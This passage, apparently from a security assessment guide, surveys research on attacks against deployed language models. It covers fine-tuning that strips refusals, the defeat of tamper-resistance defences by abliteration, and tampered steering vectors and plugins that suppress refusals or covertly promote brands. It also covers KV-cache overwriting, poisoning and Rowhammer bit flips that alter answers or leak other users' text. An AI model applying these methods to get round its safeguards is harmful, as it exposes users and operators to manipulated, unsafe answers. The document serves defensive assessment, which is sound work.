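Hossain and colleagues found that larger models were no safer. Fine-tuning on only 64 harmful examples raised the harm score to 0.86 for Qwen3-32B and 0.93 for Llama 3 70B, slightly above the scores for the 8-billion-weight versions. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals, so an operator can weaken them by accident.

### Fine-tuning through a service

A customer of a fine-tuning service never receives the weights but can change them through the training data. In *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025), Murphy, Bowen and colleagues used 100 harmful examples to fine-tune GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku and several related models. Their strongest method, which teaches a model to respond to a particular jailbreak, consistently brought harm scores close to the maximum. A training job on a closed model cost about $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours.

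The attack got past the training data screening on both OpenAI's service and the Amazon service that offered Claude. Three of the four OpenAI models tested for general knowledge kept roughly their original scores. In tests on two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, as few as 10 harmful examples removed almost all refusals. Providers may have improved their screening since these tests, but a customer would need newer results to rely on that.

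The provider of a fine-tuning service has some protection that the publisher of open weights lacks, because it can filter the fine-tuned model's answers, close the user's account and delete the model.

### How much the attacker can do afterwards

Removing refusals doesn't make a model more capable. Young cites an experiment in which an edit raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but raised a score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50. An assessor estimating the harm therefore needs to measure both what the altered model can accomplish and how often it agrees to help.

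Attackers can also train the model to be more capable. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues there fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They gave it web browsing for the biology tasks and trained it on hacking exercises for cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model was still less capable than OpenAI o3, a closed model that was below the company's "High" risk threshold in both areas. It may have slightly exceeded other open models in biology. The experiment is good evidence about what a well-equipped attacker could have done in August 2025, but later training methods might produce a more capable model from the same weights.

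### Training models to resist tampering

Developers have a strong reason to want refusals that survive tampering, because they can't recall a model after publishing its weights. Proud and Fram note that no change to the weights can make recovering harmful abilities impossible, since an attacker with enough computing power could train a model from scratch. The practical aim is to make recovery require a lot of computing power without damaging the model's useful abilities.

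Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, examined two such defences. TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the original weights so that the attacked version still refuses. In simplified form, it minimises

E_attack[L_harm(attack(θ))] + λ · L_ordinary(θ)

where L_harm is high if the attacked model prefers harmful answers, and the second term preserves ordinary abilities. SEAM instead arranges the weights so that a training step towards harmful answers damages the model's other abilities, leaving the attacker with a useless model.

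Kuo and colleagues attacked both SEAM and TAR with abliteration, which involves no fine-tuning. They made 96 edited copies of each protected version of Llama 3.1 8B and counted a prompt as successful if any copy gave a harmful answer. On prompts from BeaverTails, a set of harmful requests, the success rate rose from 2% to 73% with SEAM and from 5% to 26% with TAR. With ten edits chosen in advance on separate prompts, the attack still succeeded on 70% of prompts with SEAM and 15% with TAR. TAR's advantage is uncertain, because on another set of prompts the paper reports success rates of both 33% and 77% for what it describes as the same search.

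Defences against abliteration have the opposite weakness. Proud and Fram trained versions of Qwen3-8B to keep refusing when someone removes the refusal direction. Under that attack, these models refused 89% to nearly 100% of requests, while models with ordinary refusal training refused none. But eight steps of fine-tuning removed the refusals from every model in both groups. A claim of tamper resistance therefore needs tests with both fine-tuning and direct edits, including types of attack that the developer didn't train against.

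Independent tests of wider sets of defences have also been discouraging. Hossain and colleagues tested seven defences on three models with 8 billion weights each, and none withstood all the attacks while preserving the model's ability. A published TAR version of Llama 3 8B had the lowest worst-case harm score among five protected models, but it scored only 0.18 on the knowledge and reasoning test even before an attack, compared with about 0.45 for the original. Some defences helped against a much weaker attack that used at most 64 training steps and little harmful data, so they may reduce accidental damage.

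Another approach is to remove the dangerous knowledge, so that an attacker who removes the model's refusals still can't get it. Proud and Fram used the programming language Perl as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill. By editing a single layer of Qwen3-8B, they cut its success at Perl tasks by about half in all five runs, without exceeding their limits on damage to other skills. Training on eight examples then restored at least half of the lost performance in every run. Wider edits usually failed to reach the target without harming other abilities or cutting answers short.

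In these experiments, some models that ranked a true fact poorly as the completion of a sentence still identified it every time when asked a yes-or-no question about each candidate answer. Testing only sentence completion can therefore make knowledge look removed when it isn't, so an assessor should test for the same knowledge in several formats.

The other error comes from numerical precision. Training often uses 32-bit numbers, but developers usually release weights in a 16-bit format, and rounding can erase very small changes. In Proud and Fram's gentlest recovery attack, about 82% of the regained performance disappeared in the 16-bit version. Stronger attacks kept almost all of their gains, so developers can't rely on rounding as a defence. Both the protected model and the attacked copy need testing in the format people will run.

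Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data looks more promising, because the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained on filtered data resisted more fine-tuning than earlier studies of tamper resistance had tried. But only a developer who pretrains a model can filter its pretraining data, and an attacker who has the missing material can still supply it in the prompt. Filtering is also poorly suited to preventing misuse that relies on ordinary knowledge, such as writing phishing emails.

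### What to assume about a particular model

For a model with open weights, an assessor should assume that attackers have exact gradients, a copy that doesn't refuse requests, and unlimited opportunity to test attacks in private. OpenAI holds that before a model is published, its developer should assess the ways an attacker could feasibly modify it. If the company with the refund agent runs such a model, its testers should search for attacks on their own copy, once with the real system prompt and once with a plausible guess at it. The difference between the two results shows how much protection the company gets from keeping the prompt secret. Limits on requests to the live agent still restrict how often a customer can try a finished attack, but the customer can spend as long as they like preparing it.

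If a hosted model has open relatives, the assessor should assume that some attacks developed on them will work on it. Testers can search for attacks on the closest relative and on the most robust open model from any family, then replay the best ones on the target. The search should include readable prompts and invented conversations as well as suffixes. A model without open relatives needs the same test, since the conversations from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b worked as often on Google's Gemini 3 Flash as on OpenAI's GPT-5.

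When a hosted model offers fine-tuning, the assessor should assume that a determined customer can remove its refusals, unless the provider has recent tests showing otherwise. The provider's output filters then need to work on a model that always complies, and should be tested with such a model behind them. A company that fine-tunes for its own purposes, such as the one that trains its agent on old customer emails, should run its refusal and refund tests before and after every training job, even if all the emails are harmless.

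## Checking the running model for altered activations

Suppose the company with the refund agent runs an open-weight model on its own server. It has compared the weights file with the publisher's original, and it logs every prompt. The agent can still give tampered answers if a program on the server changes the activations h_l as they pass from one layer to the next. The weights, prompt and logs all look normal because the model generates the altered answer itself. A common way to change the activations is to add a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that pushes the model towards some behaviour. Researchers developed the method for harmless purposes, and people now share ready-made vectors online.

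### How a steering vector works

Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, made vectors for simple habits such as answering in lowercase. They took 20 prompts and gave each a second version that ended with an instruction to write only in lowercase. They ran the model on all 40 texts and recorded the state of the residual stream at the last token, after a chosen layer l. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

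v = (1/N) Σ_i h_l(x_i⁺) − (1/N) Σ_i h_l(x_i⁻)

Here x_i⁺ is a prompt with the instruction, x_i⁻ is the same prompt without it, and N is 20. To see why this isolates the habit, write the two states as

h_l(x_i⁺) = c_i + u + e_i⁺ and h_l(x_i⁻) = c_i + e_i⁻

where c_i depends on the prompt's topic, u is the shift that the instruction causes, and the e terms are leftover variation. Subtraction removes c_i from each pair, and averaging over the pairs shrinks the leftovers, so v is close to u. Software can then add the vector while the model answers some other prompt:

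h_l′ = h_l + αv

The number α sets the strength of the added vector. The later layers process h_l′ as they would a state the model had computed, so the answer tends to come out in lowercase even though nobody asked for it. Aidakhmetov and colleagues added the vector only while the model was reading the prompt, and its effect reached the answer through the cached keys and values.

The refusal direction that abliteration removes is a vector of the same kind, and pushing the activations away from it makes the model less likely to refuse. The effect ends when the software stops altering the activations, unless someone builds the change into the weights.

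*Trojan Activation Attack* (Wang and Shu, 2024; first released in 2023) was an early use of steering as an attack. Wang and Shu compared a chat model's activations with those of a "teacher" model without safety training, and used the average difference as the steering vector. For the chat version of Llama 2, for example, the teacher was the base version. They reported that steering made two chat models less truthful, more toxic and biased, and more willing to help with harmful requests. Their attacker has access to a model's public weights but can't afford to fine-tune them, and offers the steered model to others through an API or a sharing site. Cost is now a weaker reason to choose steering, because fine-tuning away a model's refusals has become cheap.

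### Choosing the layer and the strength

The vector works best in the middle layers. The early layers deal largely with word forms and grammar, so adding it there can damage the sentence, and by the last layers the next word is mostly determined. Wang and Shu plotted the activations of Llama 2 7B for refusals and for compliant answers. The two kinds were mixed at layer 7 and formed separate clusters at layer 10. Their method picks the middle layer where the activations of the chat model and the teacher model differ most.

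Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, choose the layer without a teacher. They score each layer by how evenly the activity is spread over the numbers in the stream and how many independent directions the activity uses. The score rises to a peak and then falls, and they intervene where the fall levels off. In all five models they tested, this point was between 50% and 80% of the way through the stack. Aidakhmetov and colleagues tried several layers and chose layer 14 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B and layer 18 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B.

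For the strength, α = 1 is a natural starting point. Because v is the gap between two averages, adding it once moves the average state without the habit exactly onto the average state with it. Individual states vary around the average, so a stronger push is often necessary. But each layer rescales the state to a standard length before using it, and a large αv crowds out everything else. Suppose h_l has length 10 and v has length 2 and is perpendicular to it. After rescaling, the original content keeps this share of its former strength:

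10 / √(100 + 4α²)

| α | Share of the original content that remains |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 3 | 86% |
| 10 | 45% |
| 30 | 16% |

The lengths are made up, but the pattern explains why too large an α makes the text incoherent. At α = 30, the same vector dominates the state at every token, so the next layer receives almost the same input each time, with little information about the question or the words so far. The model then starts to repeat itself or produce nonsense.

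The usable range of α can be narrow. Aidakhmetov and colleagues found that a vector in Llama 3.1 8B worked at α = 2 when they added it to the prompt alone, but produced looping text when they also added it at each step of the answer. Lowering α to 1.75 made the text usable again. Wang and Shu search for a value that achieves the intended effect while keeping the text's perplexity low, and Yan and colleagues settled on 0.6. These values aren't comparable between studies because the vectors have different lengths. A careful attacker will test for fluency before release, so a monitor that checks only for garbled text will catch only attackers who skip that test.

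### How many words an attacker can dictate

A steering vector changes a tendency. Fort (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, measured how far an attacker could go who was free to choose the activations exactly. In each trial, Fort took a context of random tokens and a random target text. A gradient search then changed the vectors of the first a tokens, just before the first layer, to make the model produce the target word for word. The longest target that still had a 50% success rate grew in proportion to the number of tokens attacked:

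t_max = κa

In Pythia-70m, a very small open model, κ was about 24, so an attacker who controlled one token's activations could dictate about 24 output tokens. When Fort replaced input tokens instead, forcing a single output token took about eight of them, a κ of 0.12.

| Pythia-70m | Activations | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens forced per token controlled | 24.2 | 0.12 |
| Bits the attacker can set per token | 8,192 | About 16 |
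| Bits needed to force one bit of output | 21.7 | 8.3 |

Changing activations gave about 200 times as much control per token as changing the tokens themselves, because an activation vector offers far more to adjust. The vector has 512 numbers of 16 bits each, while a choice from a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens carries less than 16 bits. Tokens gave more control per bit. The token attack also used a simpler search that fixed one token at a time, so a better search might narrow the per-token gap.

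The attack was about as strong with 100 ordinary tokens between the attacked token and the output as with none, and it weakened slowly as more were added.

Fort tested models with 33 million to 2.8 billion weights. Controlling each bit of output took 15 to 49 bits of input across all the models, and 15 to 25 in the Pythia models. If the Pythia range held for gpt-oss-120b, which has 2,880 numbers per token and a larger vocabulary, one token's activations would be enough to control roughly 105 to 175 tokens. This is only a guess at the scale, because gpt-oss-120b is about 40 times the size of the largest model Fort tested.

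Some attackers can reach these vectors without breaking into a server. Fort points to retrieval systems that pass documents to the model as vectors instead of text, and to models that insert images into the stream as vectors. Whoever runs such a retrieval system could write the vectors directly. Someone who uploads an image can change only the pixels, which must pass through the image encoder, so Fort's figures probably overstate what that person can do.

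### Vectors and plugins from strangers

llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, can apply a downloaded steering vector with a single option, and the sharing site Hugging Face hosts vectors for several well-known open models. *EasySteer* (2025) describes an add-on for vLLM that comes with ready-made vectors for eight kinds of application. An operator who installs one gives its author a narrow form of serving access.

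Aidakhmetov and colleagues showed that the vector's author can abuse this access even if the user checks the vector's origin. Their attacker publishes a vector together with the 40 texts behind it, but first swaps about 120 words in those texts, mostly for near-synonyms such as "letter" for "message". A gradient search chooses the swaps so that the vector also points partly away from refusal. Anyone who recomputes the vector from the texts gets the same result, and the vector still produces the advertised habit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 17 of the 960 altered texts the researchers asked it to audit.

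The experiments covered four habits on each of two small models. With the tampered vectors, the models gave harmful answers to between 20% and 55% of 100 harmful prompts. With untampered vectors at the same strength, the rate stayed below 11% in seven of the eight cases. The exception was a vector that barely produced the habit it was meant to produce. Nobody trains the model on the altered texts, so the attack isn't data poisoning, and deleting the vector removes it completely.

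The simplest repair is to subtract the part of the vector that lies along the refusal direction r:

v_safe = v − (v · r) r

This removed 82% of the added harmful answers on average and hardly affected the advertised habits. The researchers also tried rejecting any vector that pointed too strongly away from refusal. When they rebuilt their most successful attack to stay under that limit, it regained at most 9% of what it had lost. Both results are encouraging, but the defenses protect against only one kind of harm, and the defender has to know its direction in advance.

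Yan and colleagues built an attack plugin in October 2026 after auditing eight open-source steering libraries, including EasySteer and llama.cpp's vectors. None checked a signature or a hash, a short fingerprint used to detect whether a file has changed. All eight let a plugin read and write the residual stream at any layer, with no limit on the size of the change, and none monitored the result. Four could run code hidden in a downloaded file as soon as the user loaded it.

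The plugin's advertised purpose is to make a model refuse harmful requests more reliably, and it does. But it contains a second vector that promotes a brand, along with a small switch g:

h_l′ = h_l + α[g · v_brand + (1 − g) · v_refuse]

The switch multiplies the current state by a small matrix and sets g to 1 if the result is large enough, and to 0 otherwise. The attacker trains it so that questions about shopping turn it on. This separation matters because the brand and refusal vectors interfered with each other when the researchers simply added them together, and the model refused only 56% to 68% of harmful requests.

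Yan and colleagues tested the plugin on five open models with 3 to 14 billion weights, for six brands of soft drinks, sportswear and cars. They define attack success rate as the share of neutral shopping questions whose answers mention the brand. The table shows their results averaged over the six brands.

| Model | Brand mentioned, no plugin | Brand mentioned, plugin | Harmful requests refused, no plugin | Harmful requests refused, plugin |
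|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31% | 81% | 74% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 94% | 84% | 98% |
| Mistral 7B | 31% | 81% | 16% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 75% | 96% | 98% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 36% | 77% | 92% | 96% |

With the plugin, Llama 3.1 8B mentioned Coca-Cola in 97.8% of its answers, the paper's headline figure. The rate without the plugin was 26.7%, so the increase was about 71 points. For Nike, the rate rose from 48.9% to 100%. The share of Coca-Cola mentions that were positive also rose, from 41.7% to 95.5%. The study didn't measure whether anyone would buy more as a result.

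Each of the five models refused exactly as many harmful requests with the malicious plugin as with a benign version that lacked the brand vector. A user who tests only the advertised function therefore can't tell the two apart.

Yan and colleagues also propose a runtime defence called Scrubbing, which suppresses unusual changes to the activations and removes sideways shifts in their path from layer to layer. They report that it cut the attack success rate by 80% in the setting they tested. They don't set out the procedure or the detailed results, so an operator can't judge how often it would damage honest answers. An 80% cut in the headline case would leave Coca-Cola in about 20% of answers, fewer than with no plugin. They report no test against an attacker who knows about the defence and adapts to it, for instance by spreading the changes over several layers.

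The projection that worked for Aidakhmetov and colleagues wouldn't help here, because it would remove much of the refusal vector, which is the useful half of the plugin, and could leave the brand vector almost untouched.

### Whether serving access makes steering redundant

Anyone who can change activations inside the serving process could usually do something easier, such as rewriting the system prompt or replacing the finished answer. If so, activation steering would add little to the threats a deployed model already faces.

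This is mostly right for an intruder who already controls the server. Steering saves them from having to write convincing replacement text, and it keeps the logged answer identical to what the model produced. But in either case, the operator would restore clean software and find out how the intruder got in.

Two common replies to the objection are weaker than they look. The first is that a check on the weights file can't detect steering, but it can't detect a rewritten answer either. The second is that a plugin can act on only some inputs, but so can any program that edits text.

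The objection doesn't hold for attackers who can supply numbers but not code. According to the audit, loading a vector file in llama.cpp runs no code. The file's author can't edit answers or read the company's files, but can still weaken the model's refusals in every conversation, which is all the attack by Aidakhmetov and colleagues requires. The attack needs no switch to be selective, because a harmless conversation contains no refusal to suppress.

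The brand plugin is an intermediate case. Its switch is code that installs itself when the user loads the file, and code that can do this could probably rewrite answers too. Steering helps this attacker avoid suspicion, because a reviewer expects a steering plugin to alter activations but not to edit finished answers. An operator should therefore treat the author of any plugin that runs code as having full serving access.

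Serving software can also give customers this ability by accident. *vLLM plugin for interacting with activations during inference*, the documentation for a research tool called vLLM-Lens, describes how a caller can send a steering vector with a request and specify the layer, strength and token positions. A caller can also ask for the model's activations to be returned with the answer. If a company left the tool installed on a public server and passed these arguments through, any customer could read and change the model's activations during their own requests. The model's refusals would then offer little protection against a customer who wanted to remove them.

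### Steering vectors as part of a product

An operator may also steer the model on purpose, in which case the steering vectors need protecting too. The AI company Goodfire has sold steering through an API, and Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it might steer a major commercial model.

*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card for Claude Fable 5, dated June 9. The card describes a safeguard that made the model less useful for building competing frontier models, through "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" (training a small set of added weights). Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Unlike the safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, it would be invisible to the user.

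Researchers objected that they could receive a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic apologised the next day and promised to make the safeguard visible. In the revised card of June 11, Anthropic says these requests now go to an Opus model or fail with a stated reason. Anthropic also confirms that the first version of the safeguard modified the model's capabilities while the model ran, and adds that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures.

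The public record doesn't show whether Anthropic ever applied steering vectors to customers' requests, since the original card listed them as one of three possible methods. The revised card no longer includes them in the safeguard. Anthropic does steer the model in its own research, for example to reduce its awareness of being graded and see how its behaviour changes.

If a provider used steering as a safeguard, the steering vector, its strength α, and the classifier that decides when to apply it would need the same protection as the weights. An attacker could turn the safeguard off by setting α to zero, or degrade ordinary customers' answers by making the classifier apply the vector to more requests. Those customers would have trouble telling this second attack from a hidden safeguard working as intended.

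### What to inspect

An assessor can start by looking for hooks, which are functions that software attaches to a layer and that run whenever the layer does. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) note that standard vLLM restricts access to internal states, which prevents steering, so a vLLM server that can steer must have had something added to it. The assessor can compare the installed packages and plugins with a clean installation, then list the hooks on every layer of the running model and ask who needs each one. Hostile code in the process could falsify that list, so it is safer to rebuild the server from known files and see whether its behaviour changes.

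Since the libraries don't check signatures, the operator has to check them before each load. The signed record should cover the vector, the layer and α, because a change to α alone can turn a working vector into a harmful one. Formats that contain only numbers are preferable to those that can run code. A valid signature shows who published a file and that nobody has altered it since, but the file can still be harmful, as the tampered word lists demonstrate.

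The operator therefore also needs to run the model with and without the plugin on requests unrelated to its advertised purpose. For example, the operator should test a vector for Spanish answers with harmful prompts, and a refusal plugin with shopping questions. Tests of the refund agent should include claims it ought to reject. A tester would easily notice a jump in brand mentions from 29% to 94% within a few dozen questions, but only if the questions were about shopping.

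Comparing activations doesn't require guessing the attacker's purpose. The assessor records the states on the server, feeds the same tokens, including the generated answer, to a clean copy of the model, and subtracts:

d_l = h_l(server) − h_l(clean)

On an untouched server, every d_l is close to zero. Small differences remain because the order of the arithmetic varies with the server's load, and repeated clean runs show how large they get. If someone adds a steering vector after layer 20, the difference stays near zero through that layer and then equals αv, which reveals both the vector and where it was added. If the company uses a plugin deliberately, the difference should match the vector it approved. The refusal plugin from Yan and colleagues would produce two different vectors, although its description mentions only one.

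The second vector appears only when the switch turns on, so the comparison has to use real traffic. If 1% of requests turn it on, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Hooks on the same layer run in order, and a recorder that runs before the attacker's hook captures the original state, so the assessor should also record what the next layer receives.

Running a clean copy next to the server for every request would roughly double the computation. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a monitor that needs less computation and no second model. It measures the step from each layer to the next, h_l − h_(l−1), which changes smoothly on ordinary inputs, and flags answers whose steps depart from the usual pattern. A steering vector adds αv to one of these steps, but a small addition may still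 fall within normal variation. If the operator records the usual pattern while a malicious plugin is already loaded, the monitor will treat the plugin's changes as normal.

*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes open-source software that can run such checks on live vLLM traffic. A check can run inside the generation process, where it can stop an answer before the next token, or alongside it, where it causes no delay but may flag a problem too late. The operator also decides what happens when a check takes too long. For an agent that pays refunds, blocking the request is safer than letting it through unchecked. The monitor is itself a plugin with access to every customer's activations, so it belongs on the list of hooks and needs a signature like the others.

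A company that uses a hosted model can't do any of this, because it can't see the hooks or the activations. It can ask whether and under what conditions the provider steers the model, and it can send the same set of questions every week and compare the answers. This comparison would reveal a large change, but the company couldn't tell from the answers alone whether an attack, a safeguard or a new version of the model caused it.

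## Checking cached state and shared hardware

A server keeps part of a model's internal state in the KV cache, sometimes for hours, and may reuse it for other customers. An attacker who changes the cache can influence an answer without attaching anything to the model's layers. Some published attacks do this using only ordinary queries.

### What the cache holds

In each attention layer, the model computes three vectors from a token's current state u, called the query, the key and the value:

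q = u W_Q, k = u W_K, v = u W_V

The matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V are part of the weights. For token t, the model compares the query with the keys of all tokens up to t, and uses the results to take a weighted average of their values:

a_i = exp(q_t · k_i / √d) / Σ_(j≤t) exp(q_t · k_j / √d)

output for token t = Σ_(i≤t) a_i v_i

Here d is the length of the vectors. A token's key determines how much weight it gets in later computations, and its value is the information it contributes. Neither changes as the answer grows, because both depend only on that token and the tokens before it. The server therefore computes each key and value once and stores them.

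After the model has processed a prompt, each new word depends on the earlier text only through these stored vectors. If someone replaces them, the model continues as though the conversation had been different, while the text on the user's screen and in the operator's log stays the same.

Servers save more work through prefix caching, which shares the cache between requests that begin with the same text, such as a product's system prompt. vLLM divides the cache into blocks of 16 tokens and keeps one copy of each shared block for all of these requests. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026) cites records from a large provider in which requests reused system-prompt blocks for up to 20 hours. A change to a shared block can therefore last longer than any one conversation and affect every user of a product.

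### Writing to the cache

The most direct attack overwrites the cache. In *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, Ganesh, Iyer and Sankar Ananthan (2025) asked four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights to explain how to make espresso. Partway through each answer, they replaced the most recent quarter, half or three-quarters of the cache with states from a text about the life cycle of a star, a method they call History Swapping. The topic changed in 64 of 324 runs, and only when they overwrote every layer. Their settings imply that 108 runs did so, which gives a success rate of about 59% for those runs.

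The results were erratic. In one series with Qwen3 8B, replacing 25% of the cache changed the topic only after about 800 more tokens, and replacing 50% produced endless repetition. Replacing 75% immediately changed the topic to stars, but the answer still ended with a table about coffee. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that the untouched early part of the cache still held the plan for the table.

They tried only this pair of topics. Their attacker can read and write the cache in storage or as it moves between pieces of hardware. As with steering, someone with that access could usually rewrite the prompt instead, so the attack matters most for operators who keep cached data on a separate machine.

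### Flipping bits in the cache

An attacker without access to the serving software may be able to change the cache through the hardware. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses rows of memory cells so rapidly that charge leaks from neighbouring rows and flips bits there. The neighbouring rows may hold another customer's data.

In *CacheTrap*, Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues (2025) looked for single bits in the cache that, when flipped, would force the model to give a chosen answer. The cache stores each number as a sign, an exponent and a fraction, and flipping the highest exponent bit can make a small number enormous. The corrupted value then dominates the weighted average in the attention layer. The researchers searched the layers that most changed the spread of the activations, and within those layers, the largest values at the last token of the prompt. On five open models with 3 to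 8 billion weights, flipping one bit produced the chosen answer in 97% to 100% of cases.

All the test questions had between four and six possible answers, so the results don't show that one bit flip can determine a whole sentence of output. The attacker also knows more than the paper suggests. They are supposed to know only the victim's architecture, but every victim was a fine-tuned version of the public model the attacker had searched for weak bits. A model trained from scratch might have different weak bits.

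Al Nahian and colleagues report flipping the bit on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation GPU. Processing a 512-token prompt took about 226 milliseconds, and a flip takes at most 32. Among later papers, Yamamoto and Matsuura treat this as a test of the whole attack, while *BlockJack* describes it as a separate reproduction of an earlier benchmark. It is also unclear which bit was flipped, because *CacheTrap* calls it the highest exponent bit but numbers it 15, which is the sign bit in that format.

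Yamamoto and Matsuura studied a less precise attacker, who can choose which bit of a number to flip but not which number. They simulated flips in a shared system prompt on vLLM with Qwen3-8B. The table shows how flips that changed one number by a quarter to a half affected answers that had been correct.

| Task | Answers that changed | Answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | 13% | 0.3% |
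| Trivia questions | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning | 64% | 3.8% |

Counting changed answers would greatly exaggerate the harm on two of the three tasks. Even without an attack, changing which requests the server processed together made 1.5% of the multiple-choice answers wrong. Still, the damage from an attack adds up for as long as the block stays in use. At a rate of 3.8%, one flip would make about 380 of 10,000 correct answers wrong.

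The researchers also tested a system prompt that forbade medical advice. After 11 of 30 flips, the model refused a medical question but then made a medical claim anyway, though only on two of the test requests. Most of the wrong answers in the study looked like ordinary mistakes, so an operator who monitors only outputs would probably miss the fault.

### Reading someone else's blocks

*BlockJack* corrupts an entry in vLLM's table of which blocks belong to which request, leaving the cached data itself intact. For example, flipping a single bit turns block number 5 (binary 101) into 7 (binary 111), which may belong to another customer.

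If the attacker's entry changes, the answer can reveal someone else's text. In one demonstration, a user who asked about flu received advice on treating stage 2 lung cancer, which another user had asked about. If the victim's entry changes, the attacker's text shapes the victim's answer. For example, a patient with crushing chest pain and a numb arm received an answer that linked the pain to food and stress.

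The first attack, with faults simulated in software, worked on all seven open models tested, which had 1 to 9 billion weights. The researchers tested the second attack on 248 medical scenarios and counted answers that recommended less urgent care but still seemed to fit the patient's question. Their share ranged from 5% to 41%, depending on the model and on which of five judge models graded the answers. Simulated faults also worked on SGLang and on Sonar, a program derived from vLLM.

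The researchers then used real Rowhammer attacks on a computer that ran vLLM on its main processor, with a small Llama model. Within 90 minutes, they exposed another user's text in 3 of 10 campaigns and altered an answer in 8 of 10. These figures overstate what an ordinary customer could do, because the researchers used a kernel module to move the table to a vulnerable spot in memory and paused vLLM while they flipped bits, and a customer could do neither. Without the module, they got the table to the right spot in 36 of 302 attempts. The attacker also has to predict block numbers, and can only guess them once a busy server has used every block. The researchers left a full attack on a GPU to future work.

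### Poisoning the cache with ordinary queries

Prefix caching doesn't change what the model computes, because prompts that begin with the same tokens have the same keys and values for those tokens. Some newer systems, such as LMCache, also reuse the cached keys and values of a passage that appears later in a prompt, after different text. Those keys and values depend on the text that originally came before the passage, so reusing them brings traces of one prompt into another.

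*HijackKV* exploits those traces. Suppose the refund agent's server reuses passages in this way, and many requests include the company's returns policy. A fraudster sends a message with a crafted opening, followed by an exact copy of the policy. The server computes the policy's keys and values in the context of that opening and stores them under the policy's text. When another customer's request includes the policy, the server loads the stored version, and the fraudster's opening influences the answer even though it isn't in the customer's prompt.

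The attacker finds the opening with GCG, the gradient search, on a local copy of the model. In tests on three open models with about 8 billion weights each, the models gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer in 75% to 100% of cases, depending on the questions and the caching method, and in about 90% on average. The paper's headline rate of 94% matches the share of answers that changed in any way. Openings developed on Llama 3.1 8B produced the chosen answer on other models in 9% to 46% of cases.

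The researchers ran these tests on their own cache system, built with published reuse methods, and assumed that the poisoned version would get into the cache. If the server already holds an unpoisoned version of the policy, it will normally use that one, so the researchers expect the attack to work best on documents that people share only moderately often.

*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (Zhu, Jung and Szyller, 2026) describes an attack on a rarer design, in which a system saves cached reasoning from past answers and loads it for similar questions. The attacker needs no copy of the model and uses the chat interface to make it produce misleading reasoning followed by a harmless-looking passage. The system discards the reasoning and keeps the passage, whose cached keys and values still reflect the misleading reasoning. On three open models with 7 to 9 billion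 weights, the intended error appeared in 40% to 79% of cases when the victim asked the same question, and in 16% to 46% when the system retrieved saved passages for related questions.

The retrieval results on GPQA, a science test with four options per question, are weak evidence because the rate was 20% to 24%, about what random guessing would give. The programming tasks provide better evidence, with rates up to 46%. For these tests, the researchers filled the store of saved reasoning themselves instead of planting entries through the chat. A prompt injection filter flagged only 1% of the saved passages, but each passage contained the attacker's wrong answer in plain text, so a filter that checked answers might catch more.

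Zhu and colleagues also tried HijackKV on their own tasks with a limited search, and it succeeded in only 2% to 68% of cases. An assessor therefore can't apply either paper's success rate to another deployment without new tests.

### Recording access and stage separately

Both of these attackers have only query access, but their changes take effect when the server loads stored state for someone else's request. Attackers therefore no longer always need privileged access to influence another customer's internal state. An inventory should record the stage at which an attack takes effect separately from the attacker's access level.

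| Attack | What the attacker needs | Stage of influence | Serving software | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History Swapping | Read and write access to the cache | Computation of a single answer | None named | Changes made in software |
| CacheTrap | A program on the same GPU; the model's architecture | Computation of a single answer | None named | Mostly simulated flips; one reported GPU test |
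| Flips in a shared prompt | A program on the same GPU | Loading and serving | vLLM | Simulated flips only |
| BlockJack | A program on the same machine; the server's settings | Computation of a single answer | vLLM, SGLang, Sonar | Simulated faults; real flips in main memory, with shortcuts |
| HijackKV | Queries; a copy of the model or a similar one | Loading and serving | Researchers' own system | Simulated cache |
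| Reasoning-cache attack | Queries | Loading and serving | A published method for reusing reasoning | Store filled by the researchers |

None of these experiments targeted a production service. HijackKV is the most realistic threat to a company whose server reuses cached passages across customers, because it needs no hardware fault. Servers that reuse only prefixes aren't exposed to it, but prefix caching is secure only if the server matches text exactly. *BlockJack* cites 2026 work in which attackers made different inputs produce the same lookup key, and vLLM has since added countermeasures.

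### How far GPU memory can be trusted

*GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on an Nvidia GPU, causing about 16 bit flips per gigabyte of memory. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced between 72,000 and 377,000 per gigabyte on four workstation GPU models. Its program accesses the rows next to its target much more often than the decoy rows it uses to evade the memory's built-in protection.

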